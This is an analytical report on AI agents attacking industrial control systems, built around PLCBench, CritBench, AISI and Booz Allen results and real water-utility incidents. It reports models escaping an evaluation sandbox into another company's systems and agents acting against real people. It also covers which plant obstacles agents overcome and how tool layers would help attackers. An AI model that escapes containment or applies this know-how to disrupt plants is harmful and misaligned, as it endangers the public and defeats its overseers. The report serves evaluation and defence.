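Plants may vary less than the bespoke view suggests. Ten companies held 67% of the global factory automation market in 2019, according to a market report that Cary and Cebul cite, and Siemens alone had 20%. They also note that about 18,000 other sites used the safety device that Triton attacked, although the malware would have needed modification to work at any of them. Shared vendors and standards mainly help an attacker with the first two layers, reaching the network and communicating with the controller. Two plants can buy the same controller and program it quite differently, so market share is a poor guide to how much of an attack could be reused beyond those layers.

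A shared integrator may matter more than a shared vendor. Integrators design and program control systems for many customers, and a firm that serves thirty small water works has good reason to reuse its program, naming conventions and remote login method. If Alder and Birch hired the same firm, the pump command might well have the same address and role in both towns. A shared template therefore helps an attacker with the third layer, understanding the process, which a shared vendor mostly doesn't. Cary and Cebul make an exception for ready-made kits, such as swimming pool controls, whose configurations are not unique. But even with a faithful copy of the program, an attacker would still have to find out the size of the tank, the town's demand and any later local changes.

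Another reply is that crude disruption needs little understanding of the process. On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The state's IT agency knew of no active requests for residents to change how they used drinking water. In the wider campaign across several states, some utilities issued boil-water notices and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). Such attacks reach the fourth layer, physical effect, while largely skipping the third.

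Cary and Cebul accept part of this, and expected that attacks that transfer between sites might be limited to disruption rather than destruction. That is probably right about deliberate destruction, but disruption can do real harm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attacks over six months caused loss of pressure and flooding at water and wastewater utilities, with disruption in at least seven states.

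Crude attacks also weaken one of the better arguments for the bespoke view, that operators can step in. In a SANS Institute survey, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security*). Staff at one water works can run it by hand for a day while a contractor restores the PLC, but if an attack hits thirty towns that depend on the same contractor, some will wait longer for repairs.

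For AI, the most important reply is that attackers can learn about a plant during the attack. This idea predates AI agents. Cary and Cebul point out that two of Industroyer's modules guessed the names of devices on the network, which made up for gaps in the attackers' knowledge, though people still had to place the modules in the right parts of the network. *PCaaD* (2021) sought to understand the process remotely from PLCs alone, using constructs in their control programs, so that attacks could be automated without depending on the particular environment.

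AI agents make this kind of learning more flexible because they can change their approach when something doesn't work. In a test at the consulting firm Booz Allen, researchers gave AI models the network boundaries of a factory testbed but no engineering documents. Pogorelec describes how one model edited the wrong version of an operator screen, saw that the displays hadn't changed, then found and edited the version in use. This was a small example of the problem at Birch, where the system accepted a change that had no effect, and the model solved it by observing the result. In other runs, a controller at first refused a stop command, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often found another way, but this was only one testbed, and they needed human approval before any physical action.

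*PLCBench* concludes that attackers no longer need to know the target in advance, because capable agents can recover that knowledge by interacting with the target. This applies to the second and third layers, and to the fourth when the agent can observe the process. The agents in *PLCBench* had a description of the process and readings from it throughout. At Birch, an agent inside the PLC might find the tank level there, or the level might go only to a separate telemetry unit.

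Learning about a live plant can also expose the attacker. Cary and Cebul cite a report that Havex, which was only gathering information, was discovered at one plant in 2014 after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. If the report is right, the shutdown is an exception to Havex's record of causing no physical effects.

Some facts about a plant can't be learned from its controllers. Alder's float switch, for example, sends no data to the PLC. An agent with access to an up-to-date wiring diagram could find the switch there. Otherwise, the first sign of it would be the pump losing power as the tank approached its rim.

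## Why do tests of frontier models in industrial settings stay so specific?

Booz Allen's models had to navigate a factory without its documents, but only one factory. Most other public tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are just as narrow. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) covers a test of Anthropic's model Claude on PLCs that water utilities use. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, by Ho, a Stanford student, tests four models on one simulated water-treatment system and one web application. Such tests show what a model can do at one plant or with one device, but not how much work an attacker would need to do to move on to the next plant, which determines whether an attack is bespoke or generalisable. *PLCBench* is unusual in varying both the controller and the process.

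### The work of adding a plant

Tests can be larger when they need no equipment. Sabin reports that Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests in which models only had to plan attacks, including 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. *PLCBench*, a hardware-in-the-loop test that connects real controllers to a simulated physical process, reports 240 runs.

The runs themselves were quick, taking 118 hours of controller time in total, or about half an hour each. Adding a fifth controller would require another 60 runs, three for each combination of the four processes and five AI models. Those would take about 30 hours, which is not prohibitive.

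Preparing the equipment is harder. For each pairing of controller and process, the researchers had to compile a control program and load it with the manufacturer's engineering software. They also had to match every simulated sensor and actuator to an address in that controller. Then they let the plant run undisturbed for an hour to make sure it didn't fail by itself. Finally, they carried out their own attack to prove that the harmful outcome was possible. Without that check, they might have blamed an agent for failing at an impossible task. Any significant change to the control program or the simulated process meant repeating the checks.

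Testing models in industrial settings requires people who understand industrial controllers, and comparing a model with human attackers requires still more experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. Even for ordinary computer systems, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks.

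Physical equipment also carries the effects of one run into the next. An agent that fills a tank leaves it full for the next agent, and may leave altered values in the controller too. *PLCBench* therefore restored the controller and the simulated process after every run, and read the values back to confirm the reset. Runs on the same controller had to happen one at a time. A reset can't undo every change, as Forescout's researchers found when they left a controller unusable.

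Simulating everything avoids most of these costs. *ICSrange* (2019) describes an early platform with simulated industrial processes, designed to be cheap and easy to reconfigure. But a simulated controller behaves only as its programmers expected, while an attacker at a real plant has to deal with the manufacturer's software, including its faults. So researchers tend to choose between many simplified plants and a few realistic ones.

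### Safety and secrecy

Safety rules narrow the tests further. *PLCBench* limits how many messages an agent may send each second and bars it from using the controller's management functions. Booz Allen's models had to wait for human approval before anything moved. These precautions are sensible, but a real attacker wouldn't follow them, so some routes to physical harm remain untested.

Containing the agents has also become a serious problem. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, AISI reported that some agents it had given internet access during a test took sustained action against real people.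 AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October.

These incidents are a strong argument against connecting industrial tests to working plants, or to the remote services that plants depend on, even though doing so would make the tests more realistic. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real systems and that, given such failures, testers should not try to make them do so.

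Researchers withhold some details of their tests. Frenos did not name the ten models it tested. The *PLCBench* team plans to release only the code it considers safe to disclose, along with a software-only version. CSIS similarly recommends that AI developers reveal enough about their methods and limitations for others to audit them, without publishing instructions for misuse.

Secrecy makes it hard to combine narrow tests into a broader picture. Nobody outside Frenos can check whether its three best planners are among the models that *PLCBench* tested on real controllers. Governments may also know more than the public. In July, Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that American agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing frontier models. If that process includes industrial systems, broader results may already exist.

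### One simulated site, ten attempts

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks and defences. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on OT. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on Cooling Tower and on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. The model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower.

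AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that this failure is weak evidence about the model's industrial skills, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process, and its performance on the ranges was still improving as it approached the cap. With a higher cap, the April version might have got further.

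In May, AISI tested a later version of the same model. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and the corporate range in 6 of 10. A conclusion drawn in April that frontier models could not complete an OT-focused range would have been out of date within weeks.

The May result shows that an AI agent can carry an attack through at least one OT-focused network without a person directing each step. It doesn't give a precise success rate even for that network, because with 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI could narrow this range by making more attempts, but even a thousand attempts at Cooling Tower would only measure how reliably the model repeats an attack at that one site. A second plant might have a different controller, a different program and a float switch.

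Some successes depend on features that another site may lack. Pogorelec describes a Booz Allen test in which a model found one gateway with open, already authenticated connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified, so it could reach them all at once. At a factory without such a gateway, the model would have had to find another way in, perhaps a separate one for each controller.

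Cooling Tower was also easier than a well-run plant. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, and nobody was defending the network. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and at a live plant those alarms might have exposed it early. But Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, so an undefended network may be fairly realistic for some small utilities.

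The May result appears to be the latest public one for Cooling Tower. AISI has since built harder ranges, and in December it reported results for the hardest, Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a simulated enterprise network, so it is not an industrial test despite its name. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

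GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, that no security team was watching, and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

Even so, Zero Energy shows that newer models can get through an IT network much better protected than the ordinary IT that stopped Mythos Preview in April. They would probably get through the IT sections of Cooling Tower as well. If AISI ran Cooling Tower again with these models, it would learn more about their industrial skills than it did in April, though still at only one site.

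### Reading about a substation and operating it

The most detailed test of AI models on a single industrial standard is *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. It tested five models on 81 tasks about digital substations, which use computer networks to control and protect high-voltage equipment. All the substations follow the international standard IEC 61850.

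In 30 tasks, the models had to interpret configuration files from real equipment, for example by working out which devices a substation contained. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. In the other 21, the models had to communicate live with a software imitation of a substation device, and in some cases change its settings or open a circuit breaker.

The researchers ran the tasks with and without CritLayer, a purpose-built layer of tools that let the models call ready-made functions for reading from and writing to substation devices. Without it, the models relied mostly on general computer commands. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.1, the strongest model tested, and the simple average of all five models' scores.

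| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5.1 without CritLayer | GPT-5.1 with CritLayer | Five-model average without | Five-model average with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 30 | 95.7% | 94.7% | 77.5% | 92.8% |
| Recorded traffic | 30 | 85.0% | 93.3% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Live systems | 21 | 60.1% | 98.1% | 41.0% | 79.4% |
| All tasks | 81 | 82.5% | 95.1% | 65.3% | 83.4% |

Keppler and colleagues give different totals in their text than in their table. The text puts GPT-5.1's overall accuracy at 86.4% without stating whether it had CritLayer. That figure lies between the model's two scores in the table, so it may combine both kinds of run. Across all models, the text gives 77.8% with CritLayer and 58.1% without, while the table's averages are 83.4% and 65.3%. The researchers may have weighted the runs differently, but they don't explain the gap. Either way, CritLayer raised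 the overall score by 18 to 20 percentage points.

The tools helped most on live systems, where the average score almost doubled. Models often tried to write to values that only report a device's status, and some repeated themselves endlessly when a device failed without an error message. Keppler and colleagues conclude that models know the standard well but still struggle to operate live equipment. This fits most of the runs without CritLayer, but it fits GPT-5.1 with CritLayer much less well, because the model then scored higher on live systems than on files. GPT-5.1 is now well behind the frontier, and its main weakness seems to have been a lack of suitable tools, which people can supply.

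An attacker can reuse a tool layer like this. Once someone has built it for a standard, it should help at other substations that follow that standard. A water works with a different protocol would need another one. Building it adds more work to the first attack on such a site than to each later one, and that work may shrink as models write more of their own tools.

However, these scores probably overstate the models' ability to understand an unfamiliar plant. IEC 61850 prescribes a common file format and standard names for a substation's functions. At Alder and Birch, each engineer chose the labels and addresses, so a model that can read any substation file may still be unable to tell which address starts the pump.

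A good score on the live tasks also does not demonstrate a physical effect. The evaluator checked the internal state of the imitation device, such as whether a breaker command had become active. The tests included no simulated grid to respond to the command and no attempt to restore power. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot replace research on manufacturers' own devices, and plan to move some tasks to hardware-in-the-loop tests.

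### Changing more than the model

CritBench's comparison with and without tools is informative because it varies the tools available to a model. Most benchmarks vary only the model and keep the set of tasks fixed. This ranks the models fairly but doesn't show whether the best one would do as well with other tools or at another site.

To address this problem, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in July 2026 announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and other OT. *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways of using it. In "configuration transfer", testers change one or more parts of the setup, such as the instructions, the tools or the target environment, and measure the difference this makes. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

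Suppose an agent succeeds at one simulated substation. To help judge whether it could also succeed at a second plant, testers could change only the addresses, then only the protective equipment, and see which change defeats it. They could also remove documents one at a time until the agent can no longer work out the process. A single pass or fail at one site would not show which changes defeat the agent or which documents it needs.

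The announcement reports no results and doesn't specify how much the environments differ. Changing an agent's instructions is far easier than building another realistic power system, so Stormbreaker could produce hundreds of configurations and still cover only a few sites. But it is open to utilities, equipment suppliers and other national laboratories, which could contribute the variety that a single research group lacks.

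### How to test transfer

A better test would measure how well an agent performs on plants that nobody has prepared it for. Suppose testers have six controllers and six simulated processes, which can be paired to make 36 plants. They let the agent's developers practise on 12 of these, using only four of the controllers and four of the processes. The other 24 plants fall into four groups.

| Test group | Plants | What a drop in success would suggest |
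|---|---|---|
| Familiar controller and process in a new combination | 4 | The agent relied on addresses or a program from practice |
| New controller, familiar process | 8 | It has trouble communicating with unfamiliar equipment |
| Familiar controller, new process | 8 | It has trouble understanding or changing the process |
| New controller and new process | 4 | The difficulties add up, or make each other worse |

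The set of controllers tested should include at least two for each protocol. *PLCBench* has only one per protocol, so its results cannot show whether an agent failed because of the protocol or because of something else about that controller.

A test plant can count as new even if it uses a common controller. Frontier models have probably been trained on the public manuals for most of these controllers, but so would an attacker's model. Testers should withhold preparation for the particular plant, such as its address list, its control program or instructions tuned to it. They should write the programs and design the processes themselves, and keep them private so that later models can't be trained on them.

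The agent should also start from several points. In the April Cooling Tower test, one obstacle in the IT network prevented AISI from learning much about the model's industrial skills. Testers could run the attack from outside the network, from inside the control network, and with working access to the controller. If an agent fails only when it starts from outside, an attacker with a stolen password may not face the same difficulty.

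Testers need to run the checks that *PLCBench* uses on every plant, to confirm that the process is stable and that an attack could succeed. They should also state whether the model's safeguards were on. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, which suits a test of a model's capabilities, but the safeguards in the public version might block a user's request.

Active defenders are harder to include, though AISI was already planning in May to add them to its ranges. At an industrial site, they would include people who watch the process as well as the network, and the operator should be allowed to switch the pump to manual. Testers should run each plant with and without defenders, and record when somebody first noticed the attack and how far the agent had got by then. Staff who know they are being tested will watch more closely than usual, so the exercise should run long enough, and include enough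 routine faults, to make them less certain whether a problem is part of the test.

Tests would also need to measure the cost of each added target. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a capability score alone can't show how much danger a model adds. For example, language models could write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords, but the figures the paper cites showed no clear surge in attacks after ChatGPT appeared. Difficulty writing the emails was probably not what had held criminals back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda therefore want evaluations to include economic measures. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that he also wants tests to measure how much effort and money an attack takes.

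For an industrial attack, the average cost of each success is

(AI fees + human labour + equipment) per attempt ÷ success rate.

Suppose each attempt at a new plant uses $50 of AI and $150 of an expert's time, needs no special equipment, and succeeds at one plant in four. Each success then costs $800 on average. A report that counted only the AI fees for a successful run would give a cost of $50, one-sixteenth of that amount. Even the $800 leaves out the risk that a failed attempt will warn other plants.

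Testers should measure the effort each plant takes in two series of tests. In one, the agent would start afresh at every plant. In the other, it would keep its notes and any code it had written. If the tenth plant took much less effort than the first only when the agent kept its notes and code, experience would be carrying over. If every plant took equally little effort even when the agent started afresh, the attack would generalise without any experience carrying over.

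Thirty-six plants might still be too few. If an agent succeeded at all four plants where both the controller and the process were new, its true success rate on plants of that kind could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Ten out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%. Building that many plants with real controllers would be slow, so testers could create hundreds in software, then rebuild a random sample in hardware to check that the results agree. The plants would also have to resemble those in use, with their old equipment and odd local repairs.

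An average could also mislead. If an agent can break into two plants in ten for $100 each and never succeeds at the other eight, its 20% success rate looks poor, but an attacker who could recognise the easy plants in advance would choose those. The results should therefore include the cost at every plant and the features that the cheap targets share.

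## Can an AI agent adapt to controllers and processes it has not been prepared for?

In laboratory tests, only the best AI model could usually adapt to controllers and processes it had not been prepared for. The main evidence is *PLCBench*, which researchers at two Chinese universities and the University of Bristol published in August 2026. They paired four commercial controllers with four simulated processes to make 16 small plants, and five AI models attacked each plant three times. In 75 of the 240 runs (31.3%), the agent caused and sustained the intended physical effect. At least one agent succeeded at every plant.

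### What the agents knew at the start

The four controllers came from different manufacturers and used different protocols. We call them A, B, C and D instead of naming the manufacturers, because results for one device are a poor guide to the rest of its manufacturer's range. The processes were a single water tank, a heater with a cooling fan, a tank of heated liquid, and four linked tanks fed by two pumps.

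In the single tank, the agent had to raise the level too high, and with the heater it had to raise the temperature. It had to make the heated tank too full and too hot at once, even though adding cold water to raise the level also cooled the liquid. The linked tanks required the most precision, because the agent had to make one too full while keeping another within a middle range. An effect counted only if it lasted 30 consecutive seconds. The researchers judged this from their own record of the simulation and ignored the agent's claims of success.

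The researchers gave each agent a working network connection to the controller and told it the controller's network address, the kind of process it was attacking and its goal. The agent could check the state of the process at any time, and could write and run its own programs using public software libraries for industrial protocols. The researchers also gave it general advice on how to experiment and told it that the goal was achievable. They withheld the protocol, the meaning of each address inside the controller, the control program, the equations of the process and any method of attack. A run ended after 100 actions or an hour, unless the agent stopped sooner.

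This is roughly the position of an attacker at Birch who has never seen Alder. The attacker is already inside the network and can watch the tank level, but has to work out on the spot how to communicate with the controller and which value controls the pump. The test therefore doesn't cover getting into the network, and it gives the agent some help with understanding the process.

### Where the runs stopped

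| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 | 49 |
| Read valid data from the controller | 142 | 49 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 | 1 |
| Wrote a value that the process uses | 137 | 4 |
| Disturbed the process for five seconds | 115 | 22 |
| Sustained the intended effect for 30 seconds | 75 | 40 |

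Most failures happened either before the agent could read anything from the controller (98 runs) or after it had changed something that mattered to the process (62 runs). Only five runs failed in between.

That gap is surprising, because matching addresses to equipment is one of the tasks that Green and colleagues found most time-consuming for human attackers. Part of the explanation is that the researchers had written each control program for one small process, so an agent had far fewer values to sort through than at a working plant. The score also depends only on where the agent wrote the new value, so an agent that found the right address by luck would pass. But an agent that can try a value, watch the process and try another can learn what an address does from the result, so it doesn't need to understand the address before using it.

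The early failures were almost all on two controllers. Agents read data in all 60 runs on controller A and in 58 on controller B. On controller C they found the service every time but got valid data in only 12 runs. On controller D they found the service in only 12 runs, and read data in all 12. The researchers had checked that communication with every plant worked, so faulty equipment doesn't explain these failures. Of the 48 runs that failed on controller C, 40 used all 100 actions, so some might have succeeded with a higher limit.

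The later failures depended more on the process. Once an agent had changed a relevant value, it achieved the full effect in 25 of 34 runs on the single tank, but in only 11 of 33 on the linked tanks. With the heater and the heated liquid, agents disturbed the process in 65 of 70 runs but sustained the full effect in only 39. The controller keeps correcting the process, so it is easier to raise a temperature briefly than to keep it raised.

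### GPT 5.5 and the other four models

The overall rate of 31.3% averages one strong model with four much weaker ones.

| Model | Runs that read data, of 48 | Runs that changed a value the process uses | Runs that sustained the effect | Plants with at least one success, of 16 | Plants with three successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 40 | 40 | 38 (79.2%) | 16 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 29 | 15 (31.3%) | 10 | 1 |
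| Kimi K2.7 | 24 | 23 | 9 (18.8%) | 4 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 24 | 22 | 8 (16.7%) | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 23 | 5 (10.4%) | 3 | 0 |

GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 12 of its runs on controller A, 11 on B, nine on C and six on D. Its overall success rate was 38 of 48, or 79.2%, and the researchers put the plausible range at about 67% to 92%. The other four models together succeeded in 37 of 192 runs, or 19.3%. An attacker would presumably choose the best model available, so GPT 5.5's rate is a better guide to the danger than the average, assuming the model cooperates. The researchers counted a run as a failure if the model refused to continue, so the scores reflect refusals as well as skill.

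GPT 5.5 read data from the controller in 40 runs. It disturbed the process in all 40 and sustained the effect in 38, including all eight linked-tank runs in which it read data. So eight of its ten failures came from being unable to communicate with controller C or D. The weaker models had trouble both communicating with controllers and disrupting the process. Kimi K2.7, Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never read data from C or D. Even on A and B, the four weaker models succeeded in only three of 24 runs on the linked tanks, compared with 15 of 24 on the single tank. DeepSeek V4 Pro disturbed the process in 20 of the 23 runs in which it changed a relevant value, but sustained the effect in only five.

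In earlier industrial attacks, communication code carried over best and process knowledge worst. GPT 5.5 showed the reverse pattern, as it had more trouble with an unfamiliar protocol than with an unfamiliar process. People could write a reliable program for a protocol once, and an agent could then work out the process at each plant. However, GPT 5.5 had a description of each process and live readings from it, and the processes were much smaller than a refinery's.

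Moving to another of these plants took GPT 5.5 little effort. In its successful runs, it first achieved the full effect after a median of 38 actions. If its runs took the benchmark's average of about half an hour, each success required less than 40 minutes of controller time, including failed runs. This doesn't count AI fees, the work of getting into the network or the researchers' preparation of the equipment. Every run began without notes from earlier plants, so GPT 5.5's results didn't depend on practice. Repeating an attack was less certain than achieving it once. At seven of the 16 plants, GPT 5.5 failed at least one of three attempts.

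### A common protocol and better readings

The researchers changed the conditions in two further experiments to see what had held the agents back.

In one, they replaced the commercial controllers with a software controller that used a single common protocol, and ran 60 attacks on the same four processes. The agents wrote to a value that the process used in all 60 runs, compared with 137 of 240 (57.1%) on the commercial controllers. The agents then sustained the effect in half of the 60 runs, compared with 31.3% of runs on the commercial controllers. The whole improvement came from the early stages. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, the success rate was slightly lower on the software controller, at 50.0% against 54.7%.

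Controller B's results suggest that real hardware made little difference when the protocol was a common one. B used the same protocol as the software controller, and agents changed a relevant value in 58 of 60 runs and sustained the effect in 32, almost exactly as on the software. The two less accessible controllers account for most of the gap between the software and hardware results. The comparison is imperfect because an older version of Kimi attacked the software controller's single tank.

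If unfamiliar protocols are the obstacle, attackers could remove it for controllers C and D by building one tool layer like CritBench's for each protocol.

The other experiment gave agents a more detailed view of the process, including the state of pumps and heaters and a summary of recent readings. It covered three of the processes on controllers A and B, where communication was already easy, and matched 90 runs to 90 from the main test. The detailed view made no difference to whether agents could find or read the controller. Among runs in which the agent wrote to a relevant value, the success rate was 64.0% (57 of 89) with the detailed view and 44.2% (38 of 86) without it.

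GPT 5.5 succeeded in all 18 of its runs with the basic view and all 18 with the detailed one, so the increase came entirely from the other four models, which rose from 20 successes in 72 runs to 39. Detailed readings thus made up for some of what the weaker models lacked, which is why the researchers suggest keeping access to them separate from permission to issue commands. A stronger model may need fewer readings, in which case hiding them would protect a plant less.

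Some smaller trials on the software controller are relevant to the differences between Alder and Birch. The researchers scattered the linked tanks' values across unusual addresses in 14 runs and added many irrelevant values in 11 others. The agents changed a relevant value in all 25 runs. They sustained the effect in three of the 14 runs with scattered values and seven of the 11 with irrelevant values, but these rates can't be compared because different mixes of models took part. In two more runs, the agents could get readings only from the controller, and one run succeeded. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that an attacker at Birch who can't see the tank directly might still succeed.

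### Is the difficulty only friction?

The researchers conclude that complicated protocols, undocumented addresses and scarce knowledge of the target are "eroding friction rather than durable security boundaries". They mean that these obstacles slow an agent down but don't keep it out, and will slow it less as models improve.

The first half of the claim is well supported for GPT 5.5 and these 16 plants. Each plant was unfamiliar in ways that used to require long preparation, yet the agent succeeded at all 16 without it. But the researchers had included only plants where their own attack worked, so this result can't show how many real plants an agent could harm. If Birch has an overflow pipe that carries away more water than the pump can supply, for example, an agent may learn everything about the controller and still be unable to flood anything.

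The benchmark tested each model at about the same time, so it can't show whether the friction is eroding. It does show that ability matters, because GPT 5.5 often got past the controllers that completely stopped three other models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody appears to have published results for them on these plants. They are unlikely to do worse than GPT 5.5, whose record leaves room for improvement mainly on controllers C and D.

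The head start on the network weakens the claim less than it might seem to. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models in the Booz Allen tests got from a compromised machine at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They met every objective in eight scenarios. An attacker can skip this stage if the controller is reachable from the internet. The head start matters much more at a plant that keeps its control network properly separate, because an agent can't learn anything from a controller it can't reach.

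The simulated processes were a bigger advantage, partly because they were so fast. The researchers' own attack on the single tank took about 50 seconds, including the 30 seconds for which the effect had to last. Their slowest attack took less than six minutes. Alder's tank would take two hours to overflow, and many industrial processes respond more slowly still. An agent that learns by trial and error could therefore fit many experiments into an hour in the laboratory, but perhaps only a few into a day at a real plant. Waiting is little trouble for an AI agent, but each experiment gives people more time to notice it.

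No operators monitored the simulated plants. In 40 runs, the agent pushed the process into an abnormal state for at least five seconds but never achieved the full effect. At a staffed plant, some of those disturbances would have set off an alarm, and an operator might have switched to manual control and disconnected the network. Intervention would be less likely at a small water works with nobody on site overnight. The benchmark doesn't measure how often operators would have stopped GPT 5.5, but they would probably have stopped it sometimes, because it worked by experimenting on the live process.

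The test also did not cover damage to equipment or the behaviour of a whole plant. A level that stays too high for 30 seconds is a loss of control, but it may do no harm. Stuxnet's developers apparently rehearsed on real centrifuges, but an agent can't safely use a live plant to learn how equipment breaks, because the informative experiments cause damage or trigger a shutdown. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about disruption than about precise damage.

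Other conditions made the task harder. The researchers limited the agents' messages, barred them from leaving a program running in the background, and stopped every run after an hour. A real attacker could return the next day and keep notes from each plant. These restrictions probably matter less than the absence of operators, but they mean that 79.2% isn't simply an upper limit.

Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* offers a little evidence from a working industrial site, though it concerns defence. A frontier model analysed live data from the site and produced a solid first version of an investigation in about ten minutes. The company estimated that one of its best analysts would have needed about 120 hours. This is one estimate from a company that works in the field, and a first version isn't a finished investigation. Still, the result suggests that models can quickly make sense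 of a real plant's data, and an intruder who had copied the same data could use a model to analyse it in a similar way.

The claim holds best for knowledge that an agent can get from the controller or by watching the process, such as protocols, addresses and how a pump affects a level. It is much weaker for facts that the agent can't learn from either source until it is too late, such as Alder's float switch. It also depends on whether the controller accepts the agent's experiments.

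### When a controller won't accept ordinary commands

In *PLCBench*, 141 of the 142 runs that read data from a controller went on to write a value to it. The researchers had deliberately left the controllers writable. Many controllers in use, particularly older ones, are just as open. If a controller requires a password or restricts changes, an attacker can try to steal an authorised user's access or look for a flaw in the controller's software.

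Forescout's experiment gives some idea of how much work the software route takes. The company's researchers already had an exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a device) for one PLC made by the German company WAGO. They asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to another WAGO model. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the result on 1 September.

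Claude succeeded with a lot of help. The researchers had to correct its false leads, switch to a more capable version of it, and direct it to the right part of the controller's software. The final stage took eight and a half hours, spread over several days, and cost $536. Neither figure includes the earlier stages, in which one session produced an exploit that didn't work. Forescout doesn't give a cost for the researchers' time, but a specialist paid $100 an hour for the whole final stage would have cost about $850, more than the AI.

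Forescout accepts that, for now, the same expert researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and nothing in this case suggests that a beginner could have finished it with AI. The models used were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are no longer Anthropic's best, so a repeat with newer models might need less human help.

It was also one of the easier kinds of transfer. The two controllers came from the same maker and contained the same flawed component, and a published security notice had already listed the target as vulnerable. Claude could use the working exploit as a template and concentrate on the differences. The researchers also gave it a copy of the target's built-in software and a real device to test on. Another maker's controller might not contain the flaw, and the attacker would then have to find a new one first. So $536 probably underestimates the cost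 of moving between manufacturers, at least with those AI models.

Claude spent most of the final stage on a single problem specific to the target. After solving it, Claude took only 12 minutes to produce two working versions of the exploit. Another controller of the same model, running the same software, should need almost no further adaptation. An exploit of this kind could therefore spread among identical devices at almost no cost, while adapting it to each similar device might cost hundreds of dollars and take several days.

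GPT 5.5 did so much better in *PLCBench* partly because it could try again after a mistake. A controller that receives a valid but unsuitable command usually just stores the value or returns an error. Claude's mistakes crashed the device, often with no indication of what had gone wrong, and a later mistake disabled it permanently.

In a laboratory, that means paying for a new controller. An attacker who wanted precise control of a plant would have lost that control and alerted the staff, while one who only wanted to stop the plant might have succeeded by accident.

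## What have attackers done with AI against industrial targets?

Attackers have used AI to move through office networks, identify industrial equipment and write scripts that communicate with controllers. No public source shows that AI caused a physical effect at a real plant. Attacks in 2026 caused physical effects at American water utilities and French supermarkets. AI may have played a part, but nobody has established that it did. Press reports often conflate these incidents, so the table lists them separately.

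| Episode | Suspected attacker | Public evidence of AI | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Unknown | Investigators recovered AI-written scripts | Failed login to an industrial gateway |
| American controllers of several makes, from March 2026 | Group affiliated with Iran | None | Altered control programs; some disruption |
| American water utilities, late July 2026 | Iran suspected | None | Lost water pressure and flooding |
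| Siemens controllers, reported in August 2026 | Nobody named | US agencies report it without giving examples | Reading and writing data in controllers |
| French supermarkets, October 2026 | Iranian unit, according to France | One investigator's impression | Fires, damaged equipment and spoiled food |

### An industrial gateway in Monterrey

The best-documented case is an intrusion in January 2026 at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of an unidentified attacker's campaign against Mexican government bodies from December 2025 to February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 recovered items, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

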